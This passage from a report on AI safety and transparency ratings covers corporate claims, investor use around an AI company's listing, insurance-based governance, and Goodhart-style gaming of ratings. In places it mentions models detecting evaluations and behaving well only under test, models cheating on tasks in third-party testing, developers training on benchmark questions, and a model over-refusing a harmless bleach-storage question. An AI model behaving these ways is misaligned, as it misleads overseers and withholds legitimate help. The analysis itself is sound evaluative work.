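| Post on documentation for Granite 4.0 | Granite 3.3 | Granite 4.0 |
| Trust, safety and security page, November 2026 | Granite 3.3 | The whole Granite family, including 5.0 |

IBM was open about the difference in some of these cases. It told GovTech's readers that the rating predated its open models, and it named Granite 3.3 as the rated model when it announced the 95% score. *IBM Unveils Granite 3.0 AI Models With Focus on Transparency and Safety* reports that at the launch of Granite 3.0, programme director Kate Soule pointed to Stanford's high rating of Granite as a recognition that IBM aimed to uphold, which left open the possibility that the new model would fall short.

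Elsewhere IBM did not mention the difference. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, a post about new documentation for Granite 4.0, says the Granite models "hold the number one spot" on the index. In *Granite trust, safety and security*, a page that also has instructions for Granite 5.0, IBM claims the "top ranking" without naming a year or a model.

A company that documented one model thoroughly may well do the same for the next, as IBM did when it published extra machine-readable documentation for Granite 4.0. But even a company with a high score can stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs came second in 2024 and disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions from training its model. Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed none of these in 2025.

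#### Transparency in place of safety

IBM uses its transparency score to make broader claims about responsibility and safety. The headline of its research post presents the score as leadership in "responsible AI", and IBM writes in its announcement of the 95% score that the result "reinforces our mission to make AI safer". Other companies have repeated the score. Nemko Digital's *The transparency divergence in AI* recommends that organisations looking for trustworthy AI take note of IBM's score and its ISO certificate.

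IBM argues that businesses face less risk when they know how a model was made, because they can audit the data practices, repeat the evaluations and decide where to use the model. This is plausible, since a customer can't check a safety test that the developer keeps secret. But the benefit depends on whether someone does the checking, and on what they find.

The index provides little information about the result of such a check. Ten of its 100 indicators fall under risks and safeguards, and even these award points for disclosure. A company earns one point for naming the outside parties it hired to evaluate its model's risks, and another for describing how it organises its staff.

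The 95% score also doesn't show whether a model saw test questions during training, which a customer would need to know because it would inflate the model's test results. Wan and colleagues found that no company, IBM included, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

IBM separates transparency from safety better on its trust, safety and security page. It puts the transparency ranking under the heading "Built in the open", and supports its safety claims with safety benchmarks and attempts by testers to break the model. The safety claims also need checking, but they are at least based on evidence about how the model behaves. For transparency, IBM could advertise that it ranked first of 13 developers in December 2025 for what it disclosed about Granite 3.3, which the index fully supports and which would still be good publicity.

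## Do investors, lenders and insurers act on AI safety ratings?

Anthropic has had the highest overall grade in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index since July 2025, and in November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time. That sale is a good place to look for evidence of whether investors act on AI safety ratings.

Evidence that investors, lenders and insurers act on AI safety ratings varies in strength. The weakest is an investor or analyst mentioning a rating in public. Evidence that someone weighed the rating while making a decision is stronger. The strongest evidence would show that the rating changed the decision, for instance that a fund refused to buy shares in a company because of its low grade.

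Published accounts of Anthropic's offering often mention safety, but those described below don't document anyone consulting an outside safety rating. The clearest mention of a rating to investors came a year earlier, when Jain (2025) reported on the Future of Life Institute's index on Stocktwits. The story appeared on 3 December 2025, the day the institute released the index's winter edition, and doesn't document any trades.

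### How Anthropic presented safety to investors

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it files an S-1 registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages for risks in its filing.

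Anthropic makes a guarded commercial case for safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". It also called safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear, and did not disclose how much it spends. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July.

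A C+ from the Future of Life Institute doesn't include the cost of safety work or its financial return, so an investor can't calculate from the grade alone whether the work pays for itself.

Anthropic also told investors why it can't easily slow down. Its revenue depends on new models, and it described a steady run of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It also argues that it has to build more powerful AI to make AI safer, although more powerful models are more likely to act in unexpected ways. Reuters' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls this the central paradox of the offering. After a close reading of the public S-1, the newsletter thezvi concludes that Anthropic understates both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's reading, and the S-1 also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

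In the draft, Anthropic warned investors that its models may notice when someone is evaluating them, and that this significantly limits the company's ability to assess their safety. The warning matters to anyone who relies on model-level ratings, because outside testers face the same problem and have less access to the model than its developer does.

It is unclear whether the S-1 cites an outside safety rating. The passages quoted here rely on Anthropic's own account of its work. A company has good reason to be more careful in an S-1 than in an advertisement, because investors can sue over misleading statements in the filing. The risk of lawsuits also affects how useful the risk pages are as evidence. Blaine Townsend of the asset manager Bailard told Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, that he wants more than "risk factors written to protect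 against liability".

According to Raimonde, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that some investors may choose not to invest if they find its environmental, social and governance policies inadequate. The warning doesn't show that any investor has stayed away. Townsend reports that Bailard checks whether an AI company's disclosures cover its water use, its energy demand and the placing of data centres in communities that already suffer from pollution. These disclosures are the company's own and concern its environmental effects rather than safety.

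### What investors and analysts cited

Private investors mentioned safety before the listing. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, and its head of private equity investment credited the company with "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale". GIC had just bought a large stake, so it had a reason to promote the company, and the quotation gives no basis for GIC's judgment of safety.

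PitchBook (2026), which supplies data on private companies, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance before the S-1 appeared and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. The open questions were whether Anthropic's founders would control the votes, whether the company had completed a planned conversion, and whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the seven directors, would keep its status. PitchBook made the score for investors, and these questions concern who controls the company, which is only part of what the Future of Life Institute grades under Governance & Accountability.

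The S-1 showed that Anthropic's founders control the company. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They and the shareholders can also dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School says in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance months before the S-1 appeared. An investor who wanted to know who controls the company would have learned more from the filing than from the grade.

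Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50. The next table lists some of the valuations that followed, with the reasons reported in Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*, Mint's *Anthropic has a path to be the next Apple* and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Stock Sparks Rare Divide Inside One Wall Street Firm*.

| Analyst | Value per share | Main reasons reported |
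|---|---|---|
| Melius Research | $155 | Customers will use Claude more as the cost per task falls; Claude runs on several makes of chip |
| Needham | $150 | AI could take on a tenth of the world's paid work; brand and scale |
| Citizens | $125 | Claude helps to build its own successor |
| Baird | $125 | Lead among business customers; frequent new models; more efficient computing; cybersecurity |
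| CLSA | $105 | Dependence on the AI building boom; possible price cuts by rivals |
| Aswath Damodaran, New York University | $76 | Higher data centre costs; regulatory pressure |
| Felix Wang, Hedgeye | $59 | Difficulty of financing data centres; doubts about long-term demand |

None of the reasons given for these valuations is a safety rating. The closest is the regulatory pressure Damodaran cites, since safety incidents can lead to new rules. News stories report only a few reasons for each valuation, so the analysts' full notes may discuss safety at more length.

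Citizens treats the use of AI models to help build their successors as an advantage, but Anthropic also lists it as a danger. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that such models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, argues in Morningstar's *What the Anthropic IPO Means for Client Portfolios* that open-weight models tend to lack the guardrails and safety track record that businesses want for high-stakes work, which helps companies like Anthropic keep their prices up. If he is right, safety affects revenue because customers will pay more for it, and investors would care about a rating that customers trusted. Model-level ratings could test part of his claim by comparing how open and closed models behave. Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan launched theirs only after Anthropic's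 listing, so the first analysts to value the shares couldn't have used them.

Other analysts commented on how openly Anthropic had described its risks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* reports that investors may at first demand a higher return for holding AI shares. James Ooi of Tiger Brokers still sees the disclosures as a long-term benefit, because they show that managers know about the risks. In the formula from Tomei and colleagues, frank disclosure can lower a company's value by raising an investor's estimate of how much returns may vary, so a developer that discloses less may look like a safer investment until something goes wrong.

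#### Looking for an effect in the share price

The share price can't yet show whether safety ratings matter to investors. The Future of Life Institute published no new edition between the listing and 2 December, so the market had no new grade to react to. Analysts' price targets also vary so widely that a small effect would be hard to see. Wang's target is $59, while MarketBeat's *HSBC Initiates Coverage on Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT)* reports a target of $300 from Arete Research.

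The same MarketBeat note reports a delay that could be a more direct test. It says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has postponed the start of training for the next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment. Legal experts had told NPR that such delays could hurt the share price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei had promised on listing day that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

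MarketBeat classed the delay as neutral for the shares, which were up about 11% on the day of the note. But AI shares were recovering generally, and a major stock index was about to add Anthropic, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. It does suggest that the delay didn't scare many of them off.

### Index funds, lenders, shareholder votes and insurers

Index funds buy shares without forming a view on safety, because they hold whatever companies are in a published stock index. MSCI, which compiles such indexes, added Anthropic at the close of 30 November because its market value and the value of its freely traded shares were high enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Funds that track the index then had to buy Anthropic shares, and under those criteria a failing safety grade would not have stopped them.

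Lenders are concerned instead with whether the company will repay. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds have a credit rating of BB+, one step below the level that investors regard as relatively secure. No other credit rating of Anthropic turned up in the coverage, and thezvi doesn't give the reasons for this one. A lender would naturally start with Anthropic's finances. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, against $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

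Safety ratings could also influence shareholder proposals at companies such as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the AI governance measures that firms such as MSCI, Sustainalytics, ISS and S&P may sell to investors, and the price of insurance for AI. Anthropic's offering provides no evidence on these three areas. They remain unexamined, so safety ratings may or may not be used there.

If a shareholder proposal cited the Future of Life Institute's index, a high vote for the proposal would not show how many shareholders had looked at the grades. At Anthropic, such a proposal would fail if the founders opposed it, even if every other shareholder supported it. An insurer's price list would be stronger evidence, because if the insurer charged a developer less for having a better safety rating from an outside body, the rating would have changed a decision.

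### Why a careful developer can be a risky investment

A safety rating measures how well a developer prevents harm, while a financial risk rating measures how much money its owners or lenders could lose. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other, because developers don't pay for all the harm they cause and may pay for harm that others cause.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of a serious incident, and a careless one has a 5% chance. An incident at either company would do $10 billion of damage and lead to new rules that cost the other company $2 billion. The careful developer would have to pay for all the damage from its own incident, while the careless one has contracts that leave 90% of that cost with its customers.

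| | Careful but exposed | Careless but insulated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident in a year | 1% | 5% |
| Average damage a year, whoever pays | $100 million | $500 million |
| Average cost to the developer of its own incidents | $100 million | $50 million |
| Average cost to the developer of the other's incidents | $100 million | $20 million |
| Average total cost to the developer | $200 million | $70 million |

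The careful developer does a fifth as much damage as the other company, but its owners can expect to lose almost three times as much. An investor who looked only at the owners' expected losses would therefore prefer the other company, even though a safety rater should prefer the careful one.

Safety still matters to the careful developer's owners, because its average cost would rise from $200 million to $600 million if it became as careless as its rival. A good safety grade can therefore indicate that a company has reduced its own risk, but investors can't use it to rank companies by financial risk unless they also know how exposed each one is.

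Anthropic describes this exposure in its S-1, warning that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage its business even if its own models were not involved (quoted in Boston 25 News). Anthropic has the best grade in the index, but *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing it and other developers. The organisations allege that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

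Caution can also add to a company's risks. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations and to worse treatment when it bids for government contracts, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays a Politico report.

A company's structure can insulate it from a poor safety rating. Investors who buy into xAI through SpaceX also own part of a rocket business, which may do well whatever happens to xAI. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026, when xAI's latest grade from the Future of Life Institute was a D. The grade did not prevent the sale, but the total does not show what investors thought of xAI's safety.

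Tomei and colleagues value an investment with a formula that uses the investor's own expected return, so harm to other people doesn't count unless someone adds it. They acknowledge that the formula may also miss fines, lawsuits and the cost of ethical failures.

### What it would take to govern AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues want to align safety and financial risk more closely. They argue that governments should use markets alongside regulation, but don't claim that markets alone would protect the public. Their proposal starts with standardised disclosure by AI companies, which would then support four kinds of market pressure.

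An insurer could charge more to cover a risky AI system, require certain precautions before offering cover, or refuse to cover some kinds of harm. Audits would let outsiders check a company's claims without making its trade secrets public. Buyers could set common standards for the AI they purchase, and investors could examine a company's risks before investing. These pressures support one another, since both buyers and investors can use an auditor's findings.

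Cyber insurance is the closest precedent in the paper. Some insurers reduce premiums for companies with good defences and turn away companies with poor ones, which gives businesses a financial reason to improve their security. Tomei and colleagues also describe how owners of commercial property responded to rising premiums. Some lowered their premiums by putting on new roofs, which made damage less likely. Others did so by accepting higher deductibles, agreeing to pay more of any loss themselves, which left the buildings just as likely to be damaged. An AI developer could likewise accept a higher deductible instead of making its systems safer.

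The proposal needs far more data than safety ratings now provide. In an appendix, Tomei and colleagues list seven areas for standard disclosures:

- how companies acquire data and protect privacy
- the energy efficiency of data centres and algorithms
- how companies allocate computing power
- how a model is supposed to behave
- how well people can explain a model's workings
- open-source practices
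- adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.

Stanford's transparency index already covers some relevant information, including training data and energy use. But an insurer also needs to know how often AI systems lead to claims and how large those claims are. To give a discount for a good safety grade, it would need evidence that companies with good grades cause fewer or smaller losses. The Future of Life Institute grades only nine companies, a very small sample for testing this, and the practices behind their grades may change before enough claims come in.

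Test results are a little closer to what an insurer needs, because they give a frequency. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Neon cheated on tasks ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. An insurer couldn't simply charge ten times as much to cover Gemini 4 Neon, because most cheating might not cause damage that anyone would claim for, and a customer might catch the cheating before it does any harm.

Many customers may also rely on the same AI model and suffer losses at once, which Tomei and colleagues count among the obstacles to AI insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can plan for about ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and one flaw causes every loss, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years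 and $1 billion in a bad one. To set its prices and reserves, the insurer would have to know which model each customer uses, and a developer's safety grade doesn't include that information.

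## How does commercial use change what a rating measures?

If insurers gave discounts for good safety grades, or customers used them to choose suppliers, developers would have more to gain from higher scores. A developer could raise its score by making its models safer, but it could also move staff to the work that raters score, learn to pass the tests, or stay out of ratings it expects to do badly in. The same grade would then mean something different, even if the rater hadn't changed its indicators or scale.

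Most of the evidence for these effects comes from economic theory and from older measures of schools, police forces and employment offices, and little of it comes from AI ratings.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, which he republished in 1984 (Goodhart, *Problems of Monetary Management*, 1984). Central banks had observed stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, but these broke down when the banks set targets for money to steer the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's original claim that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

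In a 1976 paper on evaluating US public programmes, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. He added that the number will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both effects. Some forces under pressure to raise the rate corrupted the number by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. The pressure also corrupted the justice system, because some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, many of which, in the view of the researcher Campbell cites, they hadn't committed.

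Campbell also compared votes with census data in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions to keep voting honest and few to protect the census, but people trusted the census more. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census. He took examples like these seriously but acknowledged they were mostly anecdotal.

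An AI safety rating that nobody uses to decide how to spend money is in a similar position to the Chicago census. Its early accuracy is weak evidence that it will stay accurate once contracts depend on it.

### Who takes part

Suppose five developers deserve scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and a rater scores only those that agree to take part. If the two weakest decline, the published average is 80 instead of 60. The developer with 60 ranks last, although its score is the average for all five.

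Researchers have the same problem when people drop out of experiments. In a trial of income support in New Jersey, 25.3% of the control group left over three years, a much higher share than in the group that received the most money. Campbell warned that differences this large could make an effect appear where there was none.

Commercial use gives developers that would score badly more reason to avoid being rated, because a bad grade may now lose them customers. But buyers may also grow more suspicious of unrated developers, which would give those developers a reason to take part. An average score covers only the developers that were rated. Stanford's average transparency score for 2024, for example, leaves out five developers that were invited but were not in the index.

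The Future of Life Institute (FLI) avoids this problem because it doesn't need companies' consent. But companies can still choose which evidence its reviewers see, for example by publishing a favourable test result and keeping an unfavourable one private.

### How effort moves to what raters score

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a stronger reward can produce worse work. In its model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. A teacher, for example, can spend time on basic skills, which standard tests measure, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. If the school pays for test results, only the time spent on basic skills earns the teacher extra money, so the teacher spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

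If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

B₁ is how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes when the worker does more of the measured one. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it.

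For example, if B₁ and B₂ are both 10, C₁₂ is 1 and C₂₂ is 2, the best reward is 5. If the tasks didn't compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ would be 0 and the best reward would be 10. If C₁₂ stayed at 1 but the unmeasured task were three times as valuable (B₂ = 30), the formula would give −5, so the employer would do best to discourage the measured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when an unmeasured task is essential and competes for the worker's attention, it is best to pay a fixed wage with no reward for results. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder who hurried to earn the bonus might neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to specify in a contract.

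FLI has no indicator for how much an AI developer spends on protecting model weights from theft. A developer may therefore do more for its grade by having a security engineer spend a month documenting its policies than by having the engineer spend that month securing its servers.

An employer who sees this happening can reduce the reward, but a rater can't, because the reward for a high safety grade depends on how many customers and investors use the grade. The incentive to score well can therefore become much stronger than the indicators can support.

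The model applies less if different people do the two tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewards for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others. A developer with a separate documentation team would lose less safety work this way, although both teams would still compete for money and managers' attention.

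### Where points are cheapest in the FLI index

The FLI index is an equally weighted average of six domain grades, so raising any one of them by two full letters adds the same amount to the overall score. A D is worth 1 point, a C 2 and a B 3.

| Change in one domain | Gain in the domain | Gain in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing from D to B | 2.0 | 2.0 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |
| Existential Safety from F to C | 2.0 | 2.0 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |

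Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI could make either change, since all three have a D in Information Sharing and an F in Existential Safety. The gain would raise Z.ai's score from 0.88 to 1.21, enough to move its grade from a D- to a D.

Raising a grade in Information Sharing would probably take much less work than raising one in Existential Safety. Anthropic already has a B+ in Information Sharing, so other companies can see what earns a high grade. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Anthropic is the only company that shares both its models' system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and a specification of how the models should behave. Other developers could publish similar documents without changing their models. No company has yet shown how to earn a C in Existential Safety, and FLI's reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit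 safety strategy".

Credit for completing FLI's own survey may be even easier to earn. Suppose a reviewer weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally and gave 4 points for a completed survey and 0 for a missing one. Completing the survey would then add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. xAI didn't complete it in July 2026 and finished 0.05 short of a D-. On these assumptions, completing the survey would have raised its overall grade from an F to a D-.

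Commercial use may change what a rating measures less than it appears to. Z.ai answered the survey and still got a D in Information Sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which didn't answer it. Reviewers also consider a company's position on safety laws, and a developer that opposes regulation may find it hard to change that position.

Companies can get some credit for promises too. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute reports that they gained points in that domain for signing safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The credit can't have been large, since none of the four got more than a D-.

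These calculations show where companies have an incentive to choose safety work based on its effect on the grade, not that any company has done so.

### Gaming

When a company shifts effort toward what a rating measures, it can still produce something useful, such as better documents. Gaming the rating raises the score without improving the quality the score is meant to track.

Campbell describes a case in Texarkana, where schools hired contractors to help children who had fallen behind and paid them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and argued that improving scores on that test was what they had agreed to do. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost that value when the scores became the goal.

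An AI developer could game a safety benchmark by training a model on the benchmark's questions. It could also game a rating of its policies by writing a detailed procedure that nobody in the company follows.

Manheim and Garrabrant list four ways the link between a measure and a goal can fail, only one of which requires somebody with different goals. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example for an AI safety rating |
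|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also means choosing the luckiest measurement error | A model comes first partly because the testers happened to pick prompts it handles well |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme scores | Refusing more requests goes with safety, until a model refuses to explain how to store bleach |
| Causal | The person using the measure changes the relationship by acting on it | A rater gives every company a model safety policy, so a good policy no longer identifies careful companies |
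| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the measure | A developer trains its model on the test questions |

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional type of Goodhart's law unavoidable because no measure is exact. Even if every developer were honest, the model at the top of a ranking would probably be a little less safe than its score suggests.

The adversarial type includes cobra effects, named after a story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Commercial use of a rating can have a similar effect. A developer with no previous interest in a rating has a reason to exploit it once customers pay for a high score.

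#### A simple model of stakes and gaming

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) examines what observers can learn from a measure when people differ both in how they would naturally behave and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about people's ability to game the measure and less about their natural behaviour.

A much simpler version of the model shows why. Let a developer's score be:

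S = q + m × g

Suppose a developer's rating is q + mg, where q is its true quality, g is its ability to game the rating and m is the size of the stakes. Developer A has a quality of 80 and a gaming ability of 1, while developer B has a quality of 70 and a gaming ability of 6. When m is 1, A leads by 81 to 76. When m is 2, they tie at 82. When m is 4, B leads by 94 to 84, although neither has become safer or more dangerous.

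Across many developers, if quality and gaming ability are independent, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality is:

share = Var(q) ÷ (Var(q) + m² × Var(g))

Var means variance, a measure of how much developers differ. The table uses a variance of 1 for quality and 0.25 for gaming ability. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any AI rating.

| Stakes (m) | Share of score variance due to quality | Expected quality advantage of a developer scoring 10 points above average |
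|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 | 8 points |
| 2 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 5 points |
| 4 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 2 points |

The last column assumes that quality and gaming ability each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A company could advertise the same 10-point lead in all three rows, but at the highest stakes a customer should expect only a fifth of that lead to reflect better quality.

The share falls quickly because the formula squares m. It also depends on the variance of g, so gaming that raises every developer's score equally would not affect it. Gaming lowers the share when some developers are better at it than others, and that ability may depend on how much they can spend.

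Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to new observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. For AI ratings, this means policymakers could learn less from a grade once investors start to use it too, even if the rater changes nothing.

### Pressure on the rater

Rated companies can also try to influence the people who rate them. Campbell warned evaluators that programme administrators could sabotage an evaluation and would try to if their careers depended on it. An AI developer can withhold survey answers or refuse testers early access to a model, and it has more reason to do so the more a bad grade would harm it. A rater that relies on developers' cooperation may become reluctant to offend them.

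Raters have interests too. A first-person account of Goodhart's law, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), notes that authorities want to show that their targets are being met. Authorities may therefore tolerate manipulation that lets them claim success. A rater that hopes to start a race to the top would likewise benefit from publishing higher grades over time.

FLI's latest grades don't fit that pattern. Four of the eight companies it had also graded in winter 2025 received a lower overall grade in July 2026, and only Meta received a higher one. FLI also chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and because their grades are confidential, it is harder for a company to pressure any one of them.

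The evidence that reviewers receive is more exposed to commercial pressure than the reviewers themselves. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were independent or free to publish. OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment partly because it works with a wide range of outside testers. A paid tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid a damaging report, although skilled testing costs money and payment doesn't prove that the testers were lenient. If a tester leaves out a finding, FLI's panel can't account for it in the rating.

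### Capability gains mistaken for safety gains

A developer can raise some safety scores just by building a more capable model. For example, one set of benchmarks in the FLI index includes tests of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model might do better on such a test because it has become more knowledgeable, without any change in whether it would help someone planning an attack.

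Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar problem with two school tests. Students who do well on one tend to do well on the other, partly because test-taking skill helps on both. If a teacher trains that skill, scores on both tests rise, but a student's score on one becomes a worse predictor of their score on the other. General capability could play the same role for AI models by raising results on many benchmarks at once.

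Capability also changes how much harm a failure can do. As a hypothetical example, suppose an old model helps with 5% of dangerous requests and raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point each time, while a new model helps with only 2% but raises the chance by ten points.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 95% | 98% |
| Requests it helps with, out of 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
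| Extra successful attacks | 0.5 | 2 |

The new model has the better safety score, but people using it carry out four times as many extra attacks as people using the old one. An advertisement could still accurately claim that the new model refuses more dangerous requests than its predecessor.

More capable models may also be better at detecting tests, a problem Anthropic described in its draft prospectus. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would score higher as its detection improved.

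One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the industry's narrow definition of dangerous capabilities as an invitation to "safety-washing", in which companies promote a product as safer than its rivals when the products barely differ on the largest risks. Reviewers also likened passing safety benchmarks to clearing "basic functionality", and several pointed out that companies with strong results still had products linked to serious harm. These expert opinions don't measure how much of any company's score comes from general capability.

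### When a score improves conduct

A rating can still measure safety when sales or investment depend on it. A developer that wants a higher score will look for the easiest way to get one, which may be to make its model safer. If testers keep their questions private and change them often, training a model to refuse dangerous requests in general may take less work than guessing what the testers will ask.

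In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding a measured task helps more when working on it makes the unmeasured task easier. With the earlier values, changing C₁₂ from 1 to −1 raises the best reward from 5 to 15. For instance, a developer that has to publish how it tests for dangerous capabilities may improve its safety work if writing the report reveals a gap in its tests.

The case for a fixed wage also assumes that people do some good work without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose workers enjoy their jobs up to a point. Some AI developers may do unmeasured safety work because their staff care about it, and strong rewards for documents could crowd that work out. A developer that would otherwise do no safety work has none to lose, so even a narrow rating could improve its conduct.

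Disclosure can also be valuable in itself. If Z.ai raised its Information Sharing grade by publishing its system prompts and a behaviour specification, outsiders could check whether its models followed them. That would be a real improvement, even if it took little effort. But Z.ai's overall score would rise as much as if it had made comparable progress on controlling highly capable systems, and a customer who saw only the overall grade couldn't tell which had happened.

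A rater can reduce what companies gain from publishing empty documents by also grading their conduct, though this works only when misconduct becomes public. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but its reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company, and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Meta got a D+ in Governance & Accountability.

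The damage done by heavy use of a measure also depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur. Choosing the developer with the top safety score may do no worse than waste effort if the score is usually a little wrong, but it may mean choosing a very unsafe developer if a few such developers can score extremely well.

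A rating can also improve conduct while becoming less informative. Suppose that raising the stakes from 1 to 4 in the simple model makes every developer safer by the same amount. The share of score variance due to quality still falls from 0.8 to 0.2, because developers differ in quality no more than before. A regulator who wanted safer developers would get them, but the score would be much less help to a customer trying to choose the safest one.

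## What happened when consumer ratings became selling points?

Universities, hospitals and carmakers have advertised their ratings for decades, long enough for researchers to study how they respond to being rated. Some organisations reported data that made them look better, some became choosier about whom they served, and some improved their products. These cases show which of the effects economists predict have occurred elsewhere, and under what kind of rating, but they can't show how AI developers will behave.

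### Data that the rated organisation supplies

The American magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked colleges since the 1980s and also ranks law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used the law school ranking to study reactivity, the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. For their 2007 paper, *Rankings and Reactivity*, they conducted 140 in-depth interviews with administrators, teachers and staff.

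Interviewees described schools that moved scholarship money from students in need to applicants with high admission test scores, because those scores counted in the ranking. Some schools put applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out at the time. Others gave their unemployed graduates short-term jobs to count them as employed. These last two practices mostly changed the schools' reported figures, but moving scholarship money changed who could afford to attend.

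The ranking also influenced the data used to produce it. U.S. News took 40% of a law school's score from surveys in which academics, lawyers and judges rated the schools. Few of them knew every school, and Espeland and Sauder found that earlier rankings affected their ratings of the schools. A small, accidental fall in rank one year could therefore lower a school's reputation the next.

Interviews are a good way to learn how such practices work and why people adopt them, but they can't show how common the practices were. Some deans may also have blamed the ranking for decisions they would have made anyway.

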